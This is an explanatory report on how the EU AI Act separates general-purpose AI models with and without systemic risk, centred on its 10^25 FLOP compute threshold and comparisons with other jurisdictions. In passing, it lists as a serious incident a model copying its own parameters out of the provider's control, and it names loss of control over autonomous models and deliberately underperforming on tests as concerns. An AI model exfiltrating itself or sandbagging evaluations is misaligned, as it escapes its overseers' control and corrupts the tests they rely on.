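# Drawing the legal line between general-purpose AI models with and without systemic risk

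## The two classes of model and what the law asks of each

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of the rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as biometric identification tools, and the duties depend largely on what the product is for. A separate chapter covers the models that developers build these products on. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this chapter. The Council and the European Parliament added it later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

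That chapter sorts models by capability. Providers of every general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) have a basic set of duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. Providers of GPAI models "with systemic risk" have further duties about safety and security. The Act's main tool for identifying these models is the amount of computation used to train them. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises the providers of both classes.

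### Training, compute and powers of ten

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the parameters through training. They run examples through the model, measure how far each output is from the desired one, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. They usually start with pre-training, which is one long run on a broad mass of data, and then do shorter rounds to specialise or improve the model.

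Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than a total. Training compute typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so doubling either one roughly doubles the total.

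The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Each step in the exponent multiplies by ten, so 10^25 is a hundred times 10^23. Training a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP takes half as much compute as training one with 10^25, although the exponents differ by only one.

A worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses an H100, a common AI chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes that training runs at half that speed. At this rate, one chip would need about 640 years to perform 10^25 operations, while ten thousand chips would need a little over three weeks.

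### The definitions

The three most important definitions are in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Point (63) defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into many different downstream products. The standard example is the large language model behind a chatbot. The definition applies however the provider brings the model to market, but it excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

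Under point (64), a model's capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed" those of the most advanced GPAI models. A systemic risk, under point (65), must be "specific to" such capabilities and must have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", the chain of companies that build on the model and the people who use their products.

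The wording is abstract, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives examples of systemic risks, including models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

A model has high-impact capabilities because of how it compares with other models. The European Commission states in its guidelines that it does not take the term to mean a fixed level, and it expects the bar to rise as models improve. A model could therefore be among the most advanced in one year and drop out of that group two years later without changing. But a FLOP figure written into a law stays the same until somebody amends it, and much of the difficulty in drawing the line comes from using a fixed number to represent a rank that changes.

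### Three routes into the systemic-risk class

The current wording of the classification rule, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, provides three ways in:

- **Testing.** The model has high-impact capabilities according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models.
- **Presumption.** The model's cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP, a figure meant to pick out the most advanced models. The law then presumes high-impact capabilities, and the provider may contest that conclusion.
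- **Designation.** The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

Formally, the presumption allows a finding that would otherwise require testing. In practice, it has been the main way models enter the systemic-risk class. When the Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025, it had not yet specified the testing tools, and it noted that until it did, providers would have to notify it only if a model crossed a compute threshold.

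The routes also differ in when the extra duties begin. They apply as soon as a provider's model crosses 10^25 FLOP, and sending the Commission a counter-argument does not suspend them. If the Commission instead designates the model under Annex XIII, they apply once the provider learns of the decision.

### Who owes the duties, and what they are

The duties fall on the provider, wherever it is based. The provider is the company or person that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly. Its *General FAQ* includes downloads, cloud services and access through a programming interface. It also includes a model that a company keeps in-house, if the company's internal processes rely on it to deliver a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU.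 Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely become providers, because the Commission's threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the main duties side by side. With the exemptions for open-source models added, they divide like this:

| Duty | GPAI model without systemic risk | GPAI model with systemic risk |
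|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes, except open source | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes, except open source | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | Yes, except open source | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | Yes, within two weeks |
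| Model evaluation | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | Yes |

The duties common to both classes are largely paperwork. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider keeps a technical file on how it trained and tested the model, which the AI Office can ask to see. It gives companies that want to build on the model separate documents explaining the model's capabilities and limits. It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have reserved their works from data mining. It also publishes a summary of the training content using the AI Office's template.

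The extra duties cover how the provider develops and protects the model. Article 55 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*) requires the provider to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. In *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the Act does not define adversarial testing, and thought it might mean red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's flaws and unforeseen behaviour.

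Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Act defines them only for AI systems, and the Commission applies the definition to models by analogy. The Commission also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out of the provider's control.

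The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, not only before release. The Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include everything the same provider later does to the model.

Moving from one class to the other adds the most obligations for open-source developers. A provider that publishes its model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free licence, and earns nothing from access to the model, is exempt from both kinds of documentation and from appointing an EU representative. Under the Commission's strict reading, a provider monetises its model if it charges commercial users while letting academics use it for free, or if it offers the model only on its own advertising-funded site. A developer that meets the conditions still has to provide the copyright policy and the training summary.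 If its next model crosses 10^25 FLOP, it loses the exemptions for that model and must meet every obligation in the right-hand column.

Providers can show that they comply by following the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and that the Commission and the member states have accepted as adequate. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those with systemic-risk models. Providers that don't follow the code must show compliance another way, and the Commission has warned that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. European Parliament Research reports that formal technical standards would give providers firmer legal protection than the code does, but that as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for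 GPAI models.

### The other figure: 10^23 FLOP

The same guidelines contain a second compute figure, easily confused with the first, for deciding whether something is a GPAI model at all. The definition in point (63) has no test that a small company could apply to its own model, so the European Commission supplied an indicative one. It requires training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language (as text or speech) or to turn text into images or video.

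The figure is based on a statement in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The examples also show why the Commission preferred compute to parameter count. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (fragments of words), fell below the figure, while one with only 600 million parameters exceeded it because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

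Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the consultation draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that several of the smaller models used to set the draft figure were academic or non-profit research projects, and so poor examples of what the Act should cover.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions both above and below it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold, but it is not a GPAI model if transcription is all it does well. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be a GPAI model if it is unusually general.

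The two figures also differ in legal force. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, and a provider whose model exceeds it must argue for an exemption to avoid the extra duties. The 10^23 figure comes from guidelines that explain how the Commission will enforce the Act. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The counting rules differ too, since a provider checking its model against 10^25 has to include more kinds of computation. Roughly, a language model below 10^23 FLOP falls outside the chapter, the basic duties apply to one between 10^23 and 10^25, and all the duties apply to one above 10^25.

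### Dates and fines

The duties for both classes have applied since 2 August 2025. From that day the Commission could also decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class, but it could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines.

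Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies the later date to such a model throughout its life, and it counts the provider's further work on the model as part of that life. Updated versions built on the original pre-training run therefore seem to get the extra time too.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is the same for both classes of model. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the €15 million limit applies. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in principle be fined €15 million, three quarters of a year's sales, while a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. The Commission can fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches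 of the Act, for giving it misleading information, or for refusing it access to a model for evaluation. It must hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not delay the rules for GPAI providers or amend Articles 51 to 55. Article 51 therefore keeps its 2024 wording, including the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though by May 2026 the Commission was describing that threshold as under review.

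## Deciding which models the line should catch

Whether 10^25 FLOP is too high or too low depends on which models the law should reach. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the first full case for using compute as an "initial filter". They listed five questions for policymakers: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value of the metric to use, and what to require of the models above it. The 10^25 figure answers only the fourth. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, also recommend starting from the rule's purpose. A test of company size may be enough if the aim is to protect start-ups, but a rule meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability should test for that capability.

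### Three purposes and four invented models

A lawmaker might want the line to catch the most advanced models of the day. Heim and Koessler think it is most important to cover models beyond the current frontier, because the abilities of these models are the hardest to predict and studying them gives some warning of what is coming.

Another aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, such as any model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. A model that can do this does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one, though its risk may fall if fewer people want to misuse it or if society gets better at defending itself.

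The law could instead target models with so many users that their faults spread. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes how a bias in one leading language model could turn up in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time, because products in all three fields rely on that model. The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms by reach, with the heaviest duties beginning at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

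Four invented models show how far these aims diverge. The provider of model D removed hazardous biology from its training data.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | General ability | Can help an amateur make a biological weapon | Monthly EU users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | Best on the market | Yes | 200,000 |
| B | 2 × 10^25 | Among the best two years ago, now well behind | Yes | 50,000 |
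| C | 4 × 10^24 | Modest | No | 60 million |
| D | 8 × 10^25 | Level with A | No | 300,000 |

A rule for the most advanced models should catch A and D, one for dangerous models should catch A and B, and one for widely used models, using the 45 million figure, should catch only C. A compute threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would catch only A and D. No compute threshold can catch only the dangerous models, because any threshold low enough to include B also includes D. Nor can one catch only C, because a threshold low enough to include C includes the other models too. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP catches A, B and D, which matches none of the three aims.

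### Two definitions that pull apart

The AI Act combines these purposes. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but systemic risk by harm, reach and the potential to spread. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must satisfy both definitions to belong in the systemic-risk class. Otherwise, they point out, one of the most advanced models would count as a systemic risk even if near-perfect safeguards prevented it from doing harm.

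The wording of Article 51 is hard to reconcile with this view. In the European Commission's consolidated text, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it meets "any of the following conditions", and point (a) requires only high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge the wording but rely on the purpose and structure of the rules. The preamble doesn't support them either. According to *Recital 111*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks". Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

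The European Commission's *Article 52* offers better support for the two-part reading. A provider whose model has high-impact capabilities may argue that it "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This would make no sense if high-impact capabilities and systemic risk were the same thing. However, the provider has to prove this, or the model stays in the class. Together, the provisions look more like a rule with an exception than a two-part test. The difference matters when evidence is thin, because a two-part test would require the Commission to show that model D posed a systemic risk, whereas a rule with an exception requires D's provider to show that it doesn't.

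High-impact capabilities are probably not always necessary either. Article 51(1)(b) allows the Commission to designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those in point (a), and the recital mentions reach as an alternative to capability. This seems to allow the Commission to designate model C, but that is hard to reconcile with the definition of systemic risk. The definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, and C has no such capabilities.

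Much depends on what "specific to" means, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

- **A category of risk found only in the most advanced models.** Hardly anything would qualify, because older models can also contribute to cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **A risk from any capability that the most advanced models have.** Almost everything would qualify, including the false statements that ordinary chatbots produce.
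- **A level of risk significantly higher in the most advanced models.** Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule, but they think this is what the Act means. It fits the European Commission's text of Article 3(2), which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

Under the last reading, help with biological weapons is a systemic risk if the newest models give attackers much more help than older ones do. Large-scale discrimination, even if it is serious, is not a systemic risk if a mediocre model discriminates just as badly.

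Hacker and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the law. They describe a "moving target problem", in which a model such as B leaves the class only because its competitors have improved. They also note that people have used image models well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of real people. They propose defining systemic risk by harm alone and stating separately which models owe the extra duties. Legislators could choose those models by compute, test results, release date or company size, for openly practical reasons such as sparing small firms. They could then exempt model B to save effort without implying that it was safe.

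The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, is more favourable to a moving standard. It cites the EU's relative definition as a precedent and wants the US Congress to commission a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to the risks in question. Such a definition could keep B in the class if "dynamic" meant updating the list of dangerous capabilities and not just following the leading models.

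### What a rule can measure

Once the purpose is clear, lawmakers must choose what to measure, and the table compares five options. The first four rows broadly follow a ranking by Heim and Koessler, who did not rank the fifth, company finances.

| Measure | Available before release? | Can outsiders check it? | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate even before training | Yes, with help from data-centre operators | Moderate, through capability |
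| Tested capability | Yes, but only once there is a model to test | Partly, with access to the model | Moderate to strong |
| Risk estimate | Yes, but very uncertain | Partly, since much of it is expert judgement | Strong in principle |
| Reach | Rarely | Partly | Strong for accidents, weak for theft of the model |
| Developer's spending or revenue | Yes | Yes, though AI spending is harder to separate out | Weak and indirect |

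The measures closest to harm tend to be the hardest to obtain. Risk is hard to estimate directly because there is little historical data on harm from GPAI models and a huge number of possible scenarios. Reach is easy to express as a number, but it can't be measured until people are using the model. If anyone can download a model, its provider may never learn how many people use it.

Capability tests are a compromise and have their own problems. Heim and Koessler note that testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and that a developer could choose convenient tests or make its model underperform. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if finding a dangerous property triggers legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. That would be especially damaging while governments still rely on developers for much of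 what they know about these models.

Experts disagree about how easily outsiders can verify compute. Heim and Koessler consider it highly verifiable because a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Bommasani and colleagues are more cautious because verification requires someone who can monitor the developer's machines, whereas another laboratory can repeat a capability test. They also warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them, citing an earlier AI policy in New York that met with "widespread null compliance".

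Most developers will know which side of a compute threshold they are on, even if the counting rules are unclear in some cases. Models often differ in compute by a factor of ten or more, as Arnold and Bernardo (2025) observe in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law & AI's response to the California draft. Using more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10^26 about $70 million, so a compute threshold leaves out most small developers without mentioning company size.

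### Compute as an initial filter

Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk only indirectly. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss usually brings greater capabilities, and greater capabilities usually bring more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, which makes compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

They conclude that the law should rely on a measure only as far as its quality allows. A measure that is crude but easy to apply should trigger duties that are inexpensive or easy to reverse, such as notifying a regulator and evaluating the model. The results of the evaluation should then determine which costly safeguards the developer needs. They compare this to pollution control in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a full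 risk assessment only if it does.

By this standard, the AI Act does fairly well. Notification, evaluation and incident reporting are suitable duties for a filter. The duties to mitigate risks and secure the model go further, but Heim and Koessler considered these duties acceptable if the Code of Practice made the required measures depend on test results. They also approved of the exception in Article 52, which lets a provider correct a false alarm.

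Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute thresholds "should not be used alone", and that if policymakers use them at all, they may work best as an initial filter. They argue that models handling different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute, and that better algorithms quickly make any threshold outdated. Compute also doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model or how many people adopt it. Since 2024, developers have shifted more computation from training to inference, and they train models on other models' outputs, which complicates the count.

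This is close to Heim and Koessler's position, and the main disagreement is about how long the filter will work. Heim and Koessler expected the filter's link with risk to weaken gradually, and thought that improvements made after the main training run were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. But Arnold and Bernardo observe that, for any given amount of inference compute, the model with more training compute still tends to do better. That supports using training compute to rank models, but it does not show that any particular compute figure will continue to correspond to the same level of danger.

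Adding tests to the filter improves its results on the invented models. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP flags A, B and D. A reliable test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would then remove D, and a separate rule for reach would add C. But the law would then depend on a capability test and a user count, and would have the weaknesses of both.

### Regulating developers instead of models

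Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, propose regulating frontier AI companies instead of classifying their models. Their illustrative rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They are not committed to that amount, and they suggest that a law could count only spending on compute.

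They argue, in part, that companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would need to revise a spending figure less often. They also argue that some risks do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a hostile state build its own powerful models, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a highly capable agent and a weaker model that can provide secret details about making biological weapons.

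A company-wide rule would also avoid the question of when an updated model becomes a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities found in any of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines are different, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory.

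They acknowledge that a developer might split its research among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. But they argue that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that a split would be easy to spot because there are so few firms at the frontier.

Small developers are a harder problem. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model. These measures can also catch a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. That second criticism applies more to headcount or total revenue than to Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which counts only AI research. But a developer that reaches the frontier cheaply would escape that trigger too.

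The proposal is weakest if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no "very good answer" to how the law should deal with those developers. They maintain that the leading companies would still need special rules. This is plausible, but it means a spending test is a way to watch the most advanced developers rather than to catch every dangerous model.

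A spending test would also fit awkwardly into the AI Act, whose extra duties attach to individual models, because it could identify the company but not which of its models to evaluate. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a hybrid as a possible intermediate step, in which a company would come under the rules by training at least one model with 10^26 FLOP and the duties would then cover all its risky activities. California has since enacted a law that combines a compute figure with a revenue test.

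### The cost of each error

What counts as an error depends on the law's purpose. Catching model D is a mistake if the law is meant to address biological weapons, but correct if it is meant to cover the most advanced models.

When a rule catches a harmless model, the provider pays for evaluations, risk assessments and security that do little good, and an open-source developer loses its exemptions. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that governments have few people with the necessary technical skills, and a rule that covers too many models takes their attention away from the worrying ones, which regulators can then miss.

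When a rule misses a dangerous model, the extra duties to test it and protect it from theft don't apply. The first sign of trouble may be the harm, and Heim and Koessler point out that by then it is too late to undo. Nobody objects when a rule misses a model, whereas a provider can contest the classification if its model is wrongly included.

An invented calculation shows how to weigh the two. Suppose the duties cost €5 million per model, a disaster would cost €20 billion, and the duties would halve the chance of one. The expected benefit of covering a model is then €10 billion times the probability that it would cause the disaster without the duties. This exceeds the cost if the probability is above 1 in 2,000. If the duties cost €50 million, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 200. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well for a GPAI model, and the calculation leaves out the regulator's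 time. But it shows why Heim and Koessler recommend a higher threshold for stricter duties, and why it makes little sense to argue about a threshold without knowing which duties apply above it.

Lawmakers can also reduce errors without moving the line. Arnold and Bernardo suggest lighter duties for smaller developers, exclusions for certain groups, and exemptions for individual models, such as one that has been in use for months without contributing to the risk in question. They would also allow exclusions for open-source models, as long as the regulator could withdraw an exclusion if the models became more dangerous.

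## Choosing a compute figure

The compute thresholds in today's laws go back to two numbers that governments chose within six weeks of each other. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations. In early December, the EU's negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP for the AI Act. At the time, the EU's threshold, a tenth of the American one, covered all the leading models, while the American threshold covered none.

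### The two figures of late 2023

The executive order required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it set a lower figure of 10^23. Both figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. When *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared compute thresholds in September 2026, the EU's was in force and President Trump had revoked the American one. Neither took inference compute into account.

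Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a list of models that it believes reached 10^25 FLOP. Four of them were public by the end of 2023:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
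| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also puts the number at four. The largest of these models had used about half the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so that threshold could only cover future models. The first model that Epoch AI places above it is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. Companies may still have reported training runs that were under way while the order was in force.

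The EU set its figure just below the training compute of models people were already using. If the negotiators wanted a power of ten that included GPT-4, 10^25 FLOP was the highest available. Inflection-2 was a borderline case from the start. Its developer reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Act's presumption of systemic risk covers only models trained with more than 10^25, so whether it covers Inflection-2 depends on how the developer rounded.

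The official explanations fit this reading. Soon after the deal, the European Commission said that the models above the line were GPT-4 and probably Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. In a later FAQ, it wrote that the Act "initially" sets the figure "to capture the most advanced models". It added that training at this scale cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were doing it.

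These are statements of purpose, and none includes a calculation showing that danger begins at 10^25. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) studied the threshold for the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, they write only that the legislators "likely" chose the figure to match the most advanced models at the time of drafting. The number is best understood as a description of the market in December 2023.

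### The thresholds in four laws

Later lawmakers mostly copied the American figure. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule issued in January 2025, used 10^26 to decide which models needed controls, though the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. Two American states and South Korea then put the same number into their laws.

| Law | Figure | Revenue or cost test | Legal effect of the figure | Status in late 2026 |
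|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Presumption, which the provider may contest | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Fixed definition | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Fixed definition | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
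| South Korea, AI Basic Act and its decree | At least 10^26 FLOP | None | Fixed minimum, with further criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is | In force since January 2026; the government promised at least a year without fines |

The figure's legal effect differs between jurisdictions. In the EU, exceeding it creates only a presumption. In California and New York, a developer with no model above 10^26 has no duties under these laws, however dangerous its models are. In South Korea, a system must exceed the figure and also meet the other criteria to be covered.

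A badly chosen number matters more in the American states than in the EU. If the EU's figure is too low, providers can contest individual cases, and if it is too high, the Commission can designate the models it misses. California has neither remedy, and although its officials must review the definitions every year, only the legislature can change them.

Epoch AI puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU's figure but well under half the figure in the other three laws. The EU therefore presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, while the other laws do not cover it.

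The revenue test produces a second gap. A hypothetical start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $100 million a year would owe every duty in the systemic-risk class in the EU. In California it would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model and report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, because that duty begins at $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislators first used a threshold of $100 million in compute spending, before the amendments introduced California's revenue test.

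The laws also differ in what they count and when the duties begin. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that California adds compute used in later retraining to a model's total, and that under legislation in Illinois, developing a model is enough to trigger duties. But the central disclosure duties in the state laws begin when a company deploys the model.

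The federal government may still override the states' compute figures. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump instead issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and telling officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot itself override a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In September 2026 Huxiu was still advising Chinese developers to prepare for the state laws.

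### How many models exceed each figure

The Commission has not published a list of the models in the systemic-risk class, so estimates of how many there are come from outsiders, who often have to guess how much compute a developer used.

Epoch AI's named list is the most careful of these. It has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the latest from about the middle of 2025. To find candidates, its researchers went through recent releases from companies known to own enough hardware, high scorers on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. They calculated a model's compute when its developer had published either the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or the chips used and the training time. Otherwise, they often inferred it by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they knew.

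That second method is rough. When Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, fourteen low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no number, including those for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, whose test scores depend partly on inference compute and so are weaker evidence of their training compute. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they were above it. The count for mid-2025 therefore ranges from 9 to 55, depending on how much doubt one accepts.

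The 25 models with a numerical estimate also show how much depends on the exact figure:

| Possible threshold (FLOP) | Listed models at or above it |
|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 12 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 10^26 | 2 |

Doubling the EU's threshold would have removed nine models, more than a third of the total, including the first Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The compute estimates for the last two come from test scores, and the usual error in that method is larger than the gap between each model and the threshold. Their developers know the true figures, so this uncertainty is less of a problem for the law than for anyone trying to predict how many models it will cover.

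The two models on the list above 10^26 FLOP are Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 came out too late for the list, but in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That makes three models with public compute estimates above the American figure. The true number is probably higher, since many leading developers no longer say how much compute they use.

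The current number of models above 10^25 must also be well over 33. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. If they had kept up that pace after June 2025, the total would be close to 70 by December 2026. This extrapolation assumes that companies still train large models from scratch as often as they did in 2024.

### Why reports gave both 12 and more than 30

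In April 2026 the compliance news site Tech Jacks Solutions reported that 12 "notable" models had crossed the EU's threshold, crediting the number to Epoch AI (*12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*). A month later the site reported more than 30, again citing Epoch AI, and suggested that the rise might reflect new releases, a recount or both.

New releases cannot explain much of the difference between the two numbers, because Epoch AI had already counted over 30 models by June 2025. The numbers must measure different things. The higher one matches the broad list, which includes models with speculative estimates or no estimate. The lower one is supposed to cover only notable models, which Epoch AI defines as those that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or users, were historically important or cost a lot to develop.

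But notability alone is unlikely to explain the gap. One of Epoch AI's criteria is a development cost above $1 million, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions, so nearly every model above that threshold should qualify. More likely, the 12 are the models with a firm enough compute estimate, which would fit the nine high-precision entries on the named list. This is a guess, because the article gives no counting rule and includes a note to check some of its other figures against the original. The May report is no more reliable in its details, since it lists frontier training compute as growing 44-fold a year, while Epoch AI's own pages give a four- to fivefold increase.

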